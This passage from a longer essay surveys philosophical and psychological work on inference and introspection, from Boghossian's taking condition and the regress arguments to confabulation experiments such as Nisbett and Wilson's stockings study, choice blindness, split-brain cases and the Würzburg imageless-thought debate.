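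The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle found a parallel regress in intelligent action. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacked the view that people act intelligently by first considering a rule and then applying it. On this view, a driver who brakes gently on a wet road first thinks about the rule for wet roads. But drivers can also be clever or stupid in choosing which rule to think about. If choosing intelligently means first considering another rule, the driver can never start. Ryle concluded that some intelligence must lie in the way people do things, not in prior thoughts. If inferring is such a skill, someone can infer well without first telling herself that her premises support her conclusion.

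### Taking without believing

Boghossian once thought that such regresses couldn't be stopped, but his *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018) answers them in two steps. He says that in basic cases, taking premises to support a conclusion is an intuition, not a belief. It strikes the thinker vividly that whenever premises like these are true, the conclusion must be true too. She doesn't infer this from anything, so she needs no earlier inference to take the premises to support the conclusion.

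He explains how the taking then leads to the conclusion by comparing it to a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. The intention controls his strokes without his having to reason about each ball. Boghossian thinks the taking is tacit in quick inferences, like the rules for unlocking a phone. People follow those rules deliberately when they first get the phone, then stop thinking about them, and try to recall them only when something goes wrong.

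The tennis player example shows that a general intention can guide someone without a further inference. But this makes it less clear why reasoning needs the taking at all. If the intention can lead straight to the right stroke, the belief that it rained might lead straight to the belief that the streets are wet.

In *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, Melis (2026) reports a more general objection from Marcus. Whether we call the taking a belief, an intuition or something else, the thinker still accepts that her premises support her conclusion. If an inference needs this acceptance to justify it, the acceptance seems to need justification too. Boghossian can reply that intuitions don't need the same justification as inferences, just as seeing a bus doesn't require an argument that one's eyes are working.

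Melis suggests that taking could be a feeling. Psychologists have found that people and some other animals seem to sense how well their own thinking is going. In some experiments, subjects earn a reward for correctly classifying a pattern of dots as dense or sparse, and have to wait if they get it wrong. When they can also choose a symbol that skips the trial, they choose it mostly for borderline patterns. A feeling of uncertainty could lead them to do this without their having any thoughts about their own minds. A similar feeling might accompany the step from premises to conclusion. Since a feeling isn't the acceptance of a proposition, it doesn't add a premise for the Tortoise to write down.

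A feeling that all is well could accompany an association too, and the depressive may feel quite sure of himself. Melis therefore adds a condition about what the person would do in other circumstances. In an example adapted from Errol Lord, Sam hates Real Madrid and concludes from Barcelona's win that Real Madrid lost. The two teams were playing each other, so it's a good reason, but Sam would have reached the same conclusion from almost anything. Someone who is really reasoning wouldn't draw the conclusion unless the premises seemed to support it, and would give it up if a premise turned out to be false and she had no other reason for it. This condition is mainly what separates inference from association, and someone can meet it without knowing that she does.

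In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) make taking even less demanding. They hold that a mind takes premises to support a conclusion, at least implicitly, whenever its built-in rules guide the transition. This avoids the regress because the mind doesn't have to consult a built-in rule, but taking then involves very little grasp of one's own reasons.

### Whether inference needs taking at all

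McHugh and Way (2016) argue in *Against the Taking Condition* that we should drop the taking condition. Wright (2012) and Smithies agree, although Smithies thinks people are in a position to know all their beliefs by introspection. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference.

Besides the regress, McHugh and Way object that the condition is too demanding. Young children seem to reason, but it isn't obvious that they have the concept of a reason, or of one thing's following from another. Boghossian guesses that children acquire a simple notion of "follows from" at three or four, when they learn to distinguish appearance from reality. McHugh and Way also answer his arguments one by one:

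| What taking would explain | McHugh and Way's reply |
|---|---|
| Why it is absurd to say "it rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain doesn't support that" | The speaker is going badly wrong by her own standards, which is irrational whether or not she also has contradictory beliefs |
| Why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic | People can be only so irrational, and this limit could rule out the inference itself as easily as the taking |
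| How deductive inferences differ from inductive ones | People can reason without any view on whether their premises guarantee the conclusion or only make it likely |
| Why the depressive isn't inferring | He isn't following a rule or trying to find anything out |

They support the reply about absurdity by pointing out that it would also be absurd to say "it's raining, but I have no reason to believe it." Yet believing that it's raining can't require believing that one has a reason to believe it, because that second belief would require a third, and nobody could believe anything without believing infinitely many things. So a state of mind can commit someone to a claim she hasn't considered. McHugh and Way accept a version of this for inference. Someone who infers from the rain that the streets are wet is committed to the claim that the rain supports this conclusion, and would be irrational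 to deny it, but she needn't have thought about it.

The remaining argument for the condition, and Boghossian's main one, is about responsibility. We blame people for jumping to conclusions, but not for bad digestion or the associations that occur to them. He thinks this makes sense only if reasoning is something they do with a view about what supports what.

Mark Richard, whose argument Boghossian quotes at length, compares a reasoner to the executive in charge of quality control at a factory. She doesn't assemble the products, but she is responsible for what leaves the building. Similarly, hidden processes may deliver a person's conclusion, but she is responsible for it because she can check and reject it. Boghossian replies that this makes her responsible for keeping the belief but not for the reasoning that produced it. He adds that we wouldn't call a man irrational for mistakes about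 colour if he didn't know he was colour-blind.

Boghossian is right that these are different things to be responsible for. But when we tell someone she jumped to a conclusion, we usually mean she should have stopped to check. For that criticism to be fair, she must have been able to review her reasons, but she need not have already taken a view of them, even tacitly.

### A kind clerk and a salty pizza

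Susanna Siegel objects that people make inferences without being able to find out what their reasons were. In one example from *Inference without Reckoning*, you are queueing at a post office and it strikes you that the clerk is kind. You are responding to the clerk's tone of voice, facial expressions, friendly manner and way of handling packages, but you couldn't say so. In another, you usually eat three slices of pepperoni pizza, but tonight you stop after one and decide that it's yucky. Without knowing it, you are responding to the salt, the greasy look, some moral arguments against eating meat, and the fact that someone you dislike loves pepperoni.

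Siegel counts both as inferences because how good each conclusion is depends on how good the information behind it is. Your enemy's tastes are a poor reason to dislike a pizza, so your judgment is weaker the more it depends on them. It would also be weaker if you learned that what looked like grease was only glare from the lights.

One defence of the taking condition is that you take *something* about the clerk to show that the clerk is kind. Siegel answers that this vague thought doesn't explain your conclusion, because the clerk's tone and manner caused both. Another defence is that you take those particular features to support the conclusion but can't discover that you do. Siegel allows that this is consistent, but asks what it adds to the simpler claim that you responded to them. She describes inference as a distinctive way of responding to information. She doesn't define it, but distinguishes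 it from cases such as noticing that the sky is dark and remembering to buy lightbulbs only because "dark" brings "light" to mind.

Boghossian considers a similar case from Richard, in which someone suddenly thinks that two acquaintances are sleeping together but can't say what led him to think so. Boghossian would call this an intuition with a hidden cause, not an inference. That reasonably describes some hunches. But if he said the same about the pizza case, he would have to say that someone who rejects the pizza because of an enemy's tastes has only had a misleading impression and hasn't reasoned badly. Siegel's description seems better, because it explains why learning about the enemy's influence would give that person a reason to reconsider.

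### More of the same

The American philosopher Hilary Kornblith doubts that reflection on one's reasons deserves this special status. Philosophers value it because unreflective beliefs can come from prejudice or wishful thinking. In *On Reflection* (2012), Kornblith argues that reflection is just more mental processing and can go wrong in the same ways. When the woman asks herself whether the forecast was a good reason to wait, she forms new beliefs about what her reasons were and how good they are. If every belief must be checked before it is good enough, these new beliefs need checking too, and the checking never ends. If they can be good enough unchecked, perhaps her original belief could be too.

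Reflection can still be useful. If, say, one in ten of her conclusions is wrong and she catches nine out of ten mistakes when she checks, only one conclusion in a hundred will be a mistake she misses. But the benefit depends on how independent the check is. If she misremembers the timetable and checks her conclusion against the same memory, she won't catch the mistake.

Kornblith thinks that reasoning needs only transitions between mental states that depend on the states' content, and that other animals make such transitions. A frog will snap at a metal pellet again and again as if it were a fly. A piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing this for a particular animal it has learned is harmless. Kornblith counts the plover's behaviour as reasoning but not the frog's.

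Boghossian objects that the depressive's thoughts depend on their content too. This shows that Kornblith's definition is too broad, but the plover still differs from the depressive. The plover changes its behaviour when it has evidence that an intruder is safe, whereas nothing in the example suggests that the depressive would stop thinking about suffering if the evidence changed. The plover comes closer to meeting the condition Melis uses to exclude Sam.

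### Two cups and one reward

In 2004, the psychologist Josep Call gave great apes a task involving two cups. The ape sees that both cups are empty before a screen hides them. The experimenter then puts food in one of the cups behind the screen, so the ape knows that one cup holds food but not which. The experimenter removes the screen, shows that one cup is empty, and lets the ape choose. Many apes immediately choose the other cup without looking inside. Melis describes a 2023 repetition by Jan Engelmann and colleagues in which 14 of 16 chimpanzees did better than chance and the group chose correctly 95% of the time.

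This looks like an inference by exclusion: the food is in A or B, it isn't in A, so it's in B. An ape might just be avoiding cups it has seen to be empty, but apes also succeed in versions where they never see an empty cup. The psychologist Susan Carey and her colleagues propose a better alternative explanation for apes and human infants. An infant may simply imagine the toy in one cup. When that cup turns out to be empty, she makes a new guess and searches the other, without understanding that the toy had to be in one or the other.

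Engelmann's team tried to test this with three cups. They hid one piece of apple in a single cup and another in one of a pair of cups. The single cup was certain to contain food and each cup in the pair had an even chance, but the chimpanzees chose the single cup only 51% of the time. The team took this as a reason to doubt that chimpanzees solve the two-cup task by logic. Melis objects that the three-cup task involves comparing probabilities, which apes find difficult, so failing it shows little about their ability to reason by simple exclusion.

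Human adults don't seem to reason by pure logic either. Most fail to choose the right cards to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", but most succeed when the rule is about sealed letters and the stamps they need. If reasoning required a grasp of logical form, much ordinary human thinking wouldn't count as reasoning.

The claim that reasoning requires a grasp of one's own reasons doesn't depend on whether the chimpanzee's inference is deductive. Even on Carey's explanation, the chimpanzee replaces one guess with a better one because of what she has seen. She also combines two pieces of information, that there is food in the cups and that one of them is empty. If Marcus is right, she is reasoning from these two thoughts only if she attributes both to herself.

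In "Rational Animals" (1982), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief. If I think there is a coin in my pocket and find that there isn't, I am surprised, and Davidson held that this surprise involves recognising that what I believed was false. On his view, a creature that can't distinguish what it believes from what is true therefore has no beliefs to reason with. He thought that only creatures with language could make this distinction.

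Davidson describes the most reflective kind of human surprise. Melis replies that a chimpanzee who expects food on the left and sees an empty cup only has to change her view of where the food is. She can do that by thinking only about cups and food, without thinking that her earlier view was wrong. Davidson's view also implies that infants who search the right cup before they master the concept of belief have no beliefs about where the toy is, which rules out the most natural explanation of their success.

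Boghossian has a different reason for not counting what the chimpanzee does as inference in his sense. He is interested in reasoning for which we can hold someone responsible, and he doubts that animals have enough control over their thinking to have done otherwise. He is also reluctant to rely heavily on claims about minds we understand poorly. He may be right that the chimpanzee lacks something adults have, since nobody blames her for choosing the wrong cup. That is a reason not to hold her responsible for her choice, but she could still have worked out where the food was.

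## How well people know their own reasoning

Suppose the woman at the window tells her friend that she is waiting because a dry spell was forecast. If the access claim is true, she knows her reason because she observed her own reasoning, and she is probably right about it. Psychologists test the claim by influencing people's choices and then asking them why they made those choices.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

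The most famous result comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Interviewers pretended to run a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked for reasons. When asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

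In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". The researchers later asked them to name a detergent, expecting the pair to make them think of Tide. Across eight such tests, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. When the researchers suggested that the words had affected their answers, about a third agreed that they probably had.

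People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain their own behaviour are usually judging which causes seem plausible. If a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, he may have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody he strongly disliked had come. His explanation may well be true even though he didn't reach it by introspection.

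Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. This matters less than it might, because they were no better at predicting what would influence the participants than the participants themselves were. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

### Participants and outsiders

If people explain themselves with theories that everyone shares, an outsider should be able to explain them just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five things: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether she had excellent academic results, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader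 expected to meet her.

The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had affected each rating. The researchers worked out the actual effects by comparing the ratings of women who had been given each fact with those of women who hadn't. A group of outsiders who never saw a file said how facts like these would affect their opinion of someone. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

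| Quality | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers were right about what had affected their judgments of intelligence, but the outsiders did just as well (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

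That is a sensible standard, but this experiment is a weak application of it. Each figure compares averages for only five facts, so there is little difference between −0.31 and 0.14. Averages can also hide individual reactions. If the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, its average effect would be zero, yet every reader could have described her own reaction correctly.

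Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that several of these studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data on the job applicant, they found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes. They also argued that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that made them impossible for participants to observe. The effect of the spilled coffee, for example, is a difference between two groups of readers, and each reader belonged to only one group. To report the effect correctly, a reader would have to know how she would have rated the same applicant without the spill.

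The agreement between people's explanations and outsiders' guesses is ambiguous too. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, reject it as evidence that people lack access to their own reasoning. Outsiders may guess well because they have noticed how such facts affect them, in which case both groups would be relying partly on introspection.

The stocking result is harder to explain away, but critics have tried. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, who reviewed the research on unconscious influences in 2014, thought the interviewers had asked the wrong question. A shopper might look at the pairs from left to right and switch to each new pair that seemed no worse than the last. She would end up with the rightmost pair without caring about position, and she might have described her rule if someone had asked about it. Newell and Shanks concluded that poor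 tests of awareness had led psychologists to exaggerate the role of unconscious influences in decisions.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that the stockings study tests whether people know the *causes* of a decision, whereas introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding. This is a fair defence of introspection, but not of the access claim as most people understand it, which includes causes. When the woman says she is waiting *because* of the forecast, she is making a claim about a cause, and she thinks she knows it the same way she knows she is waiting.

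### A face nobody chose

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group's explanations were wrong, but they could seldom show that a particular person's explanation was wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to do this. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. Three times in each session, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph instead.

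People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once. Counting everyone who later said something had seemed wrong, they noticed at most 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) thought no experimental programme was then continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, and in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* they presented choice blindness as a way to do so.

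Johansson told BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the idea that people were just afraid to speak up, though politeness might explain some of the silence. Near the end of the interviews, the researchers told those who had noticed nothing about an imaginary experiment with swapped faces, and 84% of them said they would have spotted the swap.

Some participants explained their choice by mentioning a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. These are clear cases of confabulation, because that feature can't have been the reason for their choice. Others mentioned a feature of the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of someone solemn. Many explanations would have fitted either face.

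Independent raters found that people explained swapped and unswapped choices with the same confidence, detail and emotion. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, on which confabulation is normal and we need special evidence to believe that anyone's explanation is true. The similarity doesn't justify that conclusion, because people usually sound the same whether they are right or sincerely mistaken, so we can't tell from the way they talk how often they are right. The participants were also looking at a face when they answered, and may have taken the question as an invitation to say what was nice about it.

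### Forty minutes with a photograph face down

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that people fail to notice swaps because nobody helps them remember. They repeated the experiment with 30 students. After two of each student's three swapped choices, the experimenter showed the wrong photograph and asked for an explanation, as before. After the third, the experimenter left the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes.

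The student had to return in memory to the moment of choosing a face and describe what happened, step by step. Typical questions were "When you see the pictures, what happens?" and "What do you look at first?" The interviewer never asked why the student had preferred the face, and whenever the student began to justify the choice or to generalise, the interviewer steered the conversation back to the moment of choosing.

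The students detected 80% of the swaps that followed an interview and 33% of the swaps that didn't. They noticed the swap immediately in 32% of cases with an interview and 10% without one, even though the interview made them wait much longer before seeing the photograph. They also described their choices in far more detail. One compared the faces by mentally laying one over the other, like tracing paper. Another imagined a woman queuing at a bakery on a Saturday morning.

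Petitmengin and colleagues infer that the interviews gave students reliable access to how they had chosen. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that people remember faces better after being asked repeatedly to picture them. A student who remembers a face well enough to notice that the photograph has been swapped could still be wrong about having used mental tracing paper. The team suggests comparing such descriptions with recordings of eye movements, which would be a better test. The interviewer avoided describing the faces but knew which photographs had been swapped, so hints are hard to rule out.

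Even so, the result makes choice blindness weaker evidence against the access claim. Most of the students could recall what they had chosen, and had missed the other swaps because they hadn't tried to remember.

### The chicken and the shovel

Some of the most vivid confabulations come from patients whose surgeons cut the main bundle of nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In most people, the left half controls speech. It also receives what the eyes see on the right and controls the right hand, while the right half does the same for the left.

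In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient, known as P.S., a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. When asked to point to related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow, but the half of his brain that could talk hadn't seen any snow. Asked about his choices, he said without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In a similar test, a patient whose right hemisphere had received the instruction to walk got up and said he was going to get a Coke.

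Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever the person does. The cases are good evidence that someone can invent an explanation without feeling that anything is missing, since the researchers knew exactly what had caused each action. They are much weaker evidence about everyone else, because surgeons had cut the connection that could have carried information about the snow to the speaking half of P.S.'s brain. No introspection could have helped him without that connection.

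### Carruthers's theory

The British philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks we are all in something like P.S.'s position. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011) presents his theory that people learn their own thoughts in much the same way as they learn other people's. The woman knows her friend has decided to leave because the friend stands up and reaches for a coat. On this theory, she knows she has decided to wait because she hears the words "ten more minutes" in her head, notices that she isn't moving, and interprets these as signs of her decision.

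She has more to go on in her own case, because nobody else can hear her inner speech or see her mental images. Carruthers accepts that people have access to these, along with their sensations. But he denies that they have direct access to judgments and decisions, which they must work out from sensory cues. They do it so quickly and easily that it feels like observation. (If some people think with neither words nor images, as they report, they must find other cues.)

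Carruthers's main argument is that people can't tell when they are confabulating. If they had two ways to discover their own decisions, direct access and interpretation, we would expect them to notice which one they were using, as they notice whether they are reading a clock or guessing the time. But P.S. explained the shovel as readily as the chicken, and Johansson's participants were as confident defending faces they had rejected as they were defending faces they had chosen. Carruthers thinks the simplest explanation is that people always discover their decisions by interpretation.

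One reply is that errors in some cases don't show that people always infer their thoughts rather than observe them. A driver who mistakes a bush for a dog in the dark is partly guessing, but that doesn't mean she guesses in daylight. Defenders of a mixed theory can say that people observe some of their thoughts, infer the rest, and aren't good at telling which is which.

Carruthers answers that a mixed theory can accommodate any result unless it predicts when people will use each method. His own theory predicts that people will make mistakes about their thoughts whenever the cues are misleading. He cites an experiment by Gary Wells and Richard Petty in which students listened to an editorial while supposedly testing headphones. Students told to nod their heads agreed with the editorial more than those told to shake their heads. On his account, the students took their own nodding as a sign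 of agreement. But the nodding might instead have changed their opinions, which they then reported accurately.

A mixed theory can also make predictions. On one version, people have direct access to the thoughts they are attending to, but rely on interpretation when asked about causes or about thoughts they no longer remember. That would explain the results with the stockings and the shovel, and the effect of Petitmengin's interviews. Carruthers's theory may still be right about decisions, but confabulation alone doesn't establish it.

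A defender of direct access could instead accept that self-knowledge involves unconscious interpretation and say that it is still direct. Seeing a bus also requires a great deal of unconscious processing, yet some philosophers say that we see the bus directly. Carruthers replies that this won't work for self-knowledge, because the traditional view says that we know our own thoughts in a very different way from other people's. If we know both through the same kind of interpretation, that difference disappears.

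### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon's research suggests that the timing and wording of a question strongly affect how accurately people report their thinking. In the main studies that cast doubt on introspection, researchers waited until people had finished a task and then asked them why they had responded as they did. Ericsson and Simon's participants talked while they worked and didn't have to explain anything.

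Ericsson and Simon distinguish three kinds of talking. The easiest is saying aloud what is already in words, such as "carry the two". Describing an image or a smell takes longer, because the person has to find words for it, but it shouldn't change the order of the thoughts. The third kind is giving reasons, which they trust less because it tends to change people's thinking. They argue that people infer an answer when asked about something they never attended to or have since forgotten.

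Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and what their current sensations are, and acknowledge that their studies don't show what people might report if interrupted in the middle of a decision. Ericsson and Simon's method also has limits. Talking can slow people down or affect how well they do a task, and people who describe their thinking only afterwards forget or invent a good deal.

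Researchers can often check what people say aloud while solving a problem. For instance, the numbers someone mutters during a long multiplication fit some methods and not others. Someone's claim that they chose a face for its kind eyes is much harder to check.

### Homes, films and food

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues checked people's explanations of their preferences. They recruited American adults online, in samples that matched the population by age, race and gender. After exclusions, 723 people each made 100 choices, either between two imaginary rental homes or between two real films. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then said how much they had cared about each feature.

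The researchers worked out what people had really cared about by fitting mathematical models to their choices. In the standard model, an option's value is the sum of its scores on each feature, multiplied by the weight the person gives that feature:

*value* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and everything else zero. A home that scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen is worth 0.375 + 0.18, or 0.555. A bigger home with a terrible kitchen, scoring 0.8 and 0.1, is worth 0.62, so she should choose it. From 100 choices, the researchers could estimate the weights that best explained them.

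They also tested whether people used three shortcuts: considering only one feature, treating every feature they cared about as equally important, and noting which option was better on each feature but not by how much. Participants read descriptions of these shortcuts and said whether they had used them.

To find out whether participants knew more than an outsider could, the researchers showed another 421 people all the choices that one participant had made. They paid these observers according to how accurately they described that person's weights and shortcuts.

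| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and actual weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same correlation for observers | About 0.63 | Not tested | About 0.32 |
| Participants who described their whole method correctly (17% by guessing) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Participants therefore passed Nisbett and Wilson's test by describing their choices more accurately than well-informed outsiders did. The result for the weights also surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes experiment to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher figure.

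About half the participants in the homes experiments had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. But leaving them out reduced the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. A more serious limitation is that the experiments made introspection easy. The features were laid out in a table, and the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. As far as anyone knows, no unnoticed influence like the position of the stockings affected their choices.

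Participants might also have used general knowledge about themselves. Someone who knows that she hates small homes doesn't need to observe her choices to say that size mattered. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate. They suggest a better test would be to change people's weights with a subtle visual cue and see whether they report the change. If they could, it would be hard to deny that they were introspecting.

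A recent study of food choices found much less self-knowledge. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) gave 471 people 27 choices between foods that varied in nine ways, and asked them to rank what mattered to them. The factor they ranked first matched the most important factor inferred from their choices in only 12.9% of cases, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Perhaps people know less about why they eat what they eat, or prefer to say that they care about health. But with only 27 choices, some of the mismatches may come from errors in measuring what people valued. Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed many choices to measure one person's weights accurately, so they used 100.

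### Content, steps and causes

How well people can introspect depends heavily on whether they are reporting what they are thinking, the steps of their reasoning or its causes, so no single verdict on introspection fits the evidence.

| Access to | Usually good when | Often poor when |
|---|---|---|
| What she is thinking | She is attending to the thought now | She has to recall an opinion that has since changed |
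| The steps | She says her thoughts aloud as she has them | The steps are automatic, or she describes them long afterwards |
| The causes | She was deliberately weighing them, or they are obvious | They are unnoticed or seem irrelevant |

People have good access to the content of their current thoughts. Even Nisbett and Wilson accept this, and Carruthers's doubts are about how people get that access and whether they can tell a decision from a sentence in their heads. Access to a thought gets worse quickly with time. In a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman that Nisbett and Wilson describe, high-school students discussed whether to bus children between districts to integrate schools. A student working for the researchers argued persistently against whatever the others believed. Most of those in favour of busing changed their minds and then remembered having been against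 it all along, although they knew the researchers had their original answers. None of the students thought the discussion had changed their opinion.

People usually know which thoughts they attended to, but know little about how one thought led to the next. Nisbett and Wilson describe an acquaintance who claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He probably did think of it first, but he had no idea how he had remembered his uncle's surname.

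Access to causes is the least reliable. Morris's participants did well with features they were looking at and comparing, which suggests that people often know what they considered. They do badly with causes they never considered, such as the position of a pair of stockings. So the woman may be right that she thought about the forecast and gave it a lot of weight. She is less able to say whether she would have trusted it as much if she hadn't been comfortable where she was.

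The access claim is too strong, because people don't reliably observe how one thought leads to another or what else influences their thinking. A version limited to the thoughts they are attending to and the considerations they deliberately weigh has much better support.

### Solving a problem without knowing how

People who give false explanations of their reasoning have usually still made a choice or solved a problem, which counts against the strongest versions of the claim that thinking requires introspection. In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Most people found some solutions, such as using an extension cord, but Maier kept asking for another. When they had been stuck for several minutes, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging.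 Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other.

Nisbett and Wilson report that fewer than a third of Maier's participants mentioned his hint, a swinging cord, even after persistent questioning. One said, "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found to be a useless hint. All of them said the twirling weight had helped and the swinging cord hadn't.

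These people were wrong about what had led them to the answer, but it would be strange to say they hadn't worked it out. They had a goal, responded to relevant evidence and found a method that achieved it. If reasoning required accurate knowledge of its causes, a person could fail to count as having solved a problem just because she was wrong about which hint had helped.

A defender of the claim that thinking requires introspection could reply that the idea of a pendulum came first, and that the reasoning began when people saw that a weight would make the cord swing within reach. On this view, they were aware of their reasoning and could report it. The reply is reasonable, and Maier's experiment can't refute it. But it weakens the claim, which now requires people to be aware only of their premises and conclusion, and no longer requires them to know where these came from.

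Morris's experiments give reason to doubt that thinking requires knowing how one weighs reasons. Some participants described their weights almost perfectly, while others did worse than chance. Factors such as how well the models fitted people's choices and how well people understood the questions explained at most about a quarter of this variation. Suppose that two people both give size three times as much weight as the kitchen and choose the same homes, but only one of them can report those weights afterwards. The other knows less about herself, but she compared the homes in the same way.

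## Thinking without mental images or inner speech

Someone who can't say how she solved a problem may still have had something in mind while she solved it, such as a picture of a swinging cord or the words "tie a weight to it". A defender of the inner theatre could therefore admit that people see little of how their thinking works, but still claim that thoughts consist of mental images or inner speech. On this view, a person experiencing neither wouldn't be thinking.

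### The Würzburg experiments

Between 1901 and 1907, psychologists at the University of Würzburg in Germany gave one another small problems and then described what had gone through their minds. In one of Karl Marbe's experiments, observers lifted two weights and judged which was heavier. They reported sensations and sometimes images, but found nothing that made the experience a judgment. Karl Bühler asked harder questions, such as whether people in the Middle Ages knew Pythagoras's theorem. His observers, who were experienced psychologists, often said that the decisive thought had come without any image.

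Edward Titchener, who ran the psychology laboratory at Cornell University, didn't believe the Würzburg observers who reported thinking without images. He thought that careful observers would always find some image or bodily sensation, however faint. In *Lectures on the Experimental Psychology of the Thought-Processes*, he said that even the word "meaning" gave him a picture of the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into something dark. He also complained that the Würzburg observers were reporting what their thoughts were about, as in "I thought of the theorem", instead of describing the experience.

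That complaint was fair, but Titchener's image of a scoop does little to support his case. The same image could have accompanied a thought about gardening, so thinking about meaning must involve more than having the image. Even if every thought came with an image, the image might contribute nothing to the thought.

The Würzburg group's most useful discovery was about how instructions affect thinking. Henry Watt showed people a word, such as "bird", and asked them to name, for example, a broader category ("animal") or a part ("wing"). He had them describe separately the preparation, the appearance of the word, the search for an answer and the answer itself. He expected the search to be the most revealing stage, but people often had little to say about it. They had thought about the instruction during the preparation, and when the word appeared, a suitable answer simply came.

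Narziss Ach found the same with numbers. Someone who sees a 6 and a 2 will think "eight" if she has prepared to add and "four" if she has prepared to subtract, and she needn't think of the instruction again. Ach also gave some people instructions under hypnosis, which they later followed without remembering them.

This is awkward for the theatre picture whether or not Titchener was right about images. Two people could have exactly the same things on their inner screens, a 6 and a 2, and go on to different thoughts because they had different tasks, which neither was thinking about at that moment. So a complete list of what appeared on the screen would leave out part of what made the sequence reasoning.

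The two laboratories never settled their dispute about images, because Titchener could say that an observer who found no image hadn't looked hard enough, and the Würzburgers could say that any image she did find was incidental. Wilhelm Wundt, the founder of experimental psychology, added that nobody can concentrate on a difficult question while observing herself answer it. Bühler's observers had to rely on memory, and they might easily have forgotten a faint image.

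According to Hurlburt and Akhter's *Unsymbolized thinking* (2008), the observers at the two laboratories mostly agreed about what the experience was like. The paper cites a 1993 review by Christine Monson and Russell Hurlburt, which found that the two groups disagreed over how to interpret the reports. The Würzburgers took them as evidence of a new element of thought, and Titchener's group did not. If this is right, the failure casts more doubt on whether people's descriptions of their thinking can establish what thoughts are made of than on whether people can give them. Many psychologists nonetheless took it as a reason to give up introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *European Responses*, some in Germany turned from studying the general workings of the mind to studying individual people's values and motives.

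### Six beeps a day

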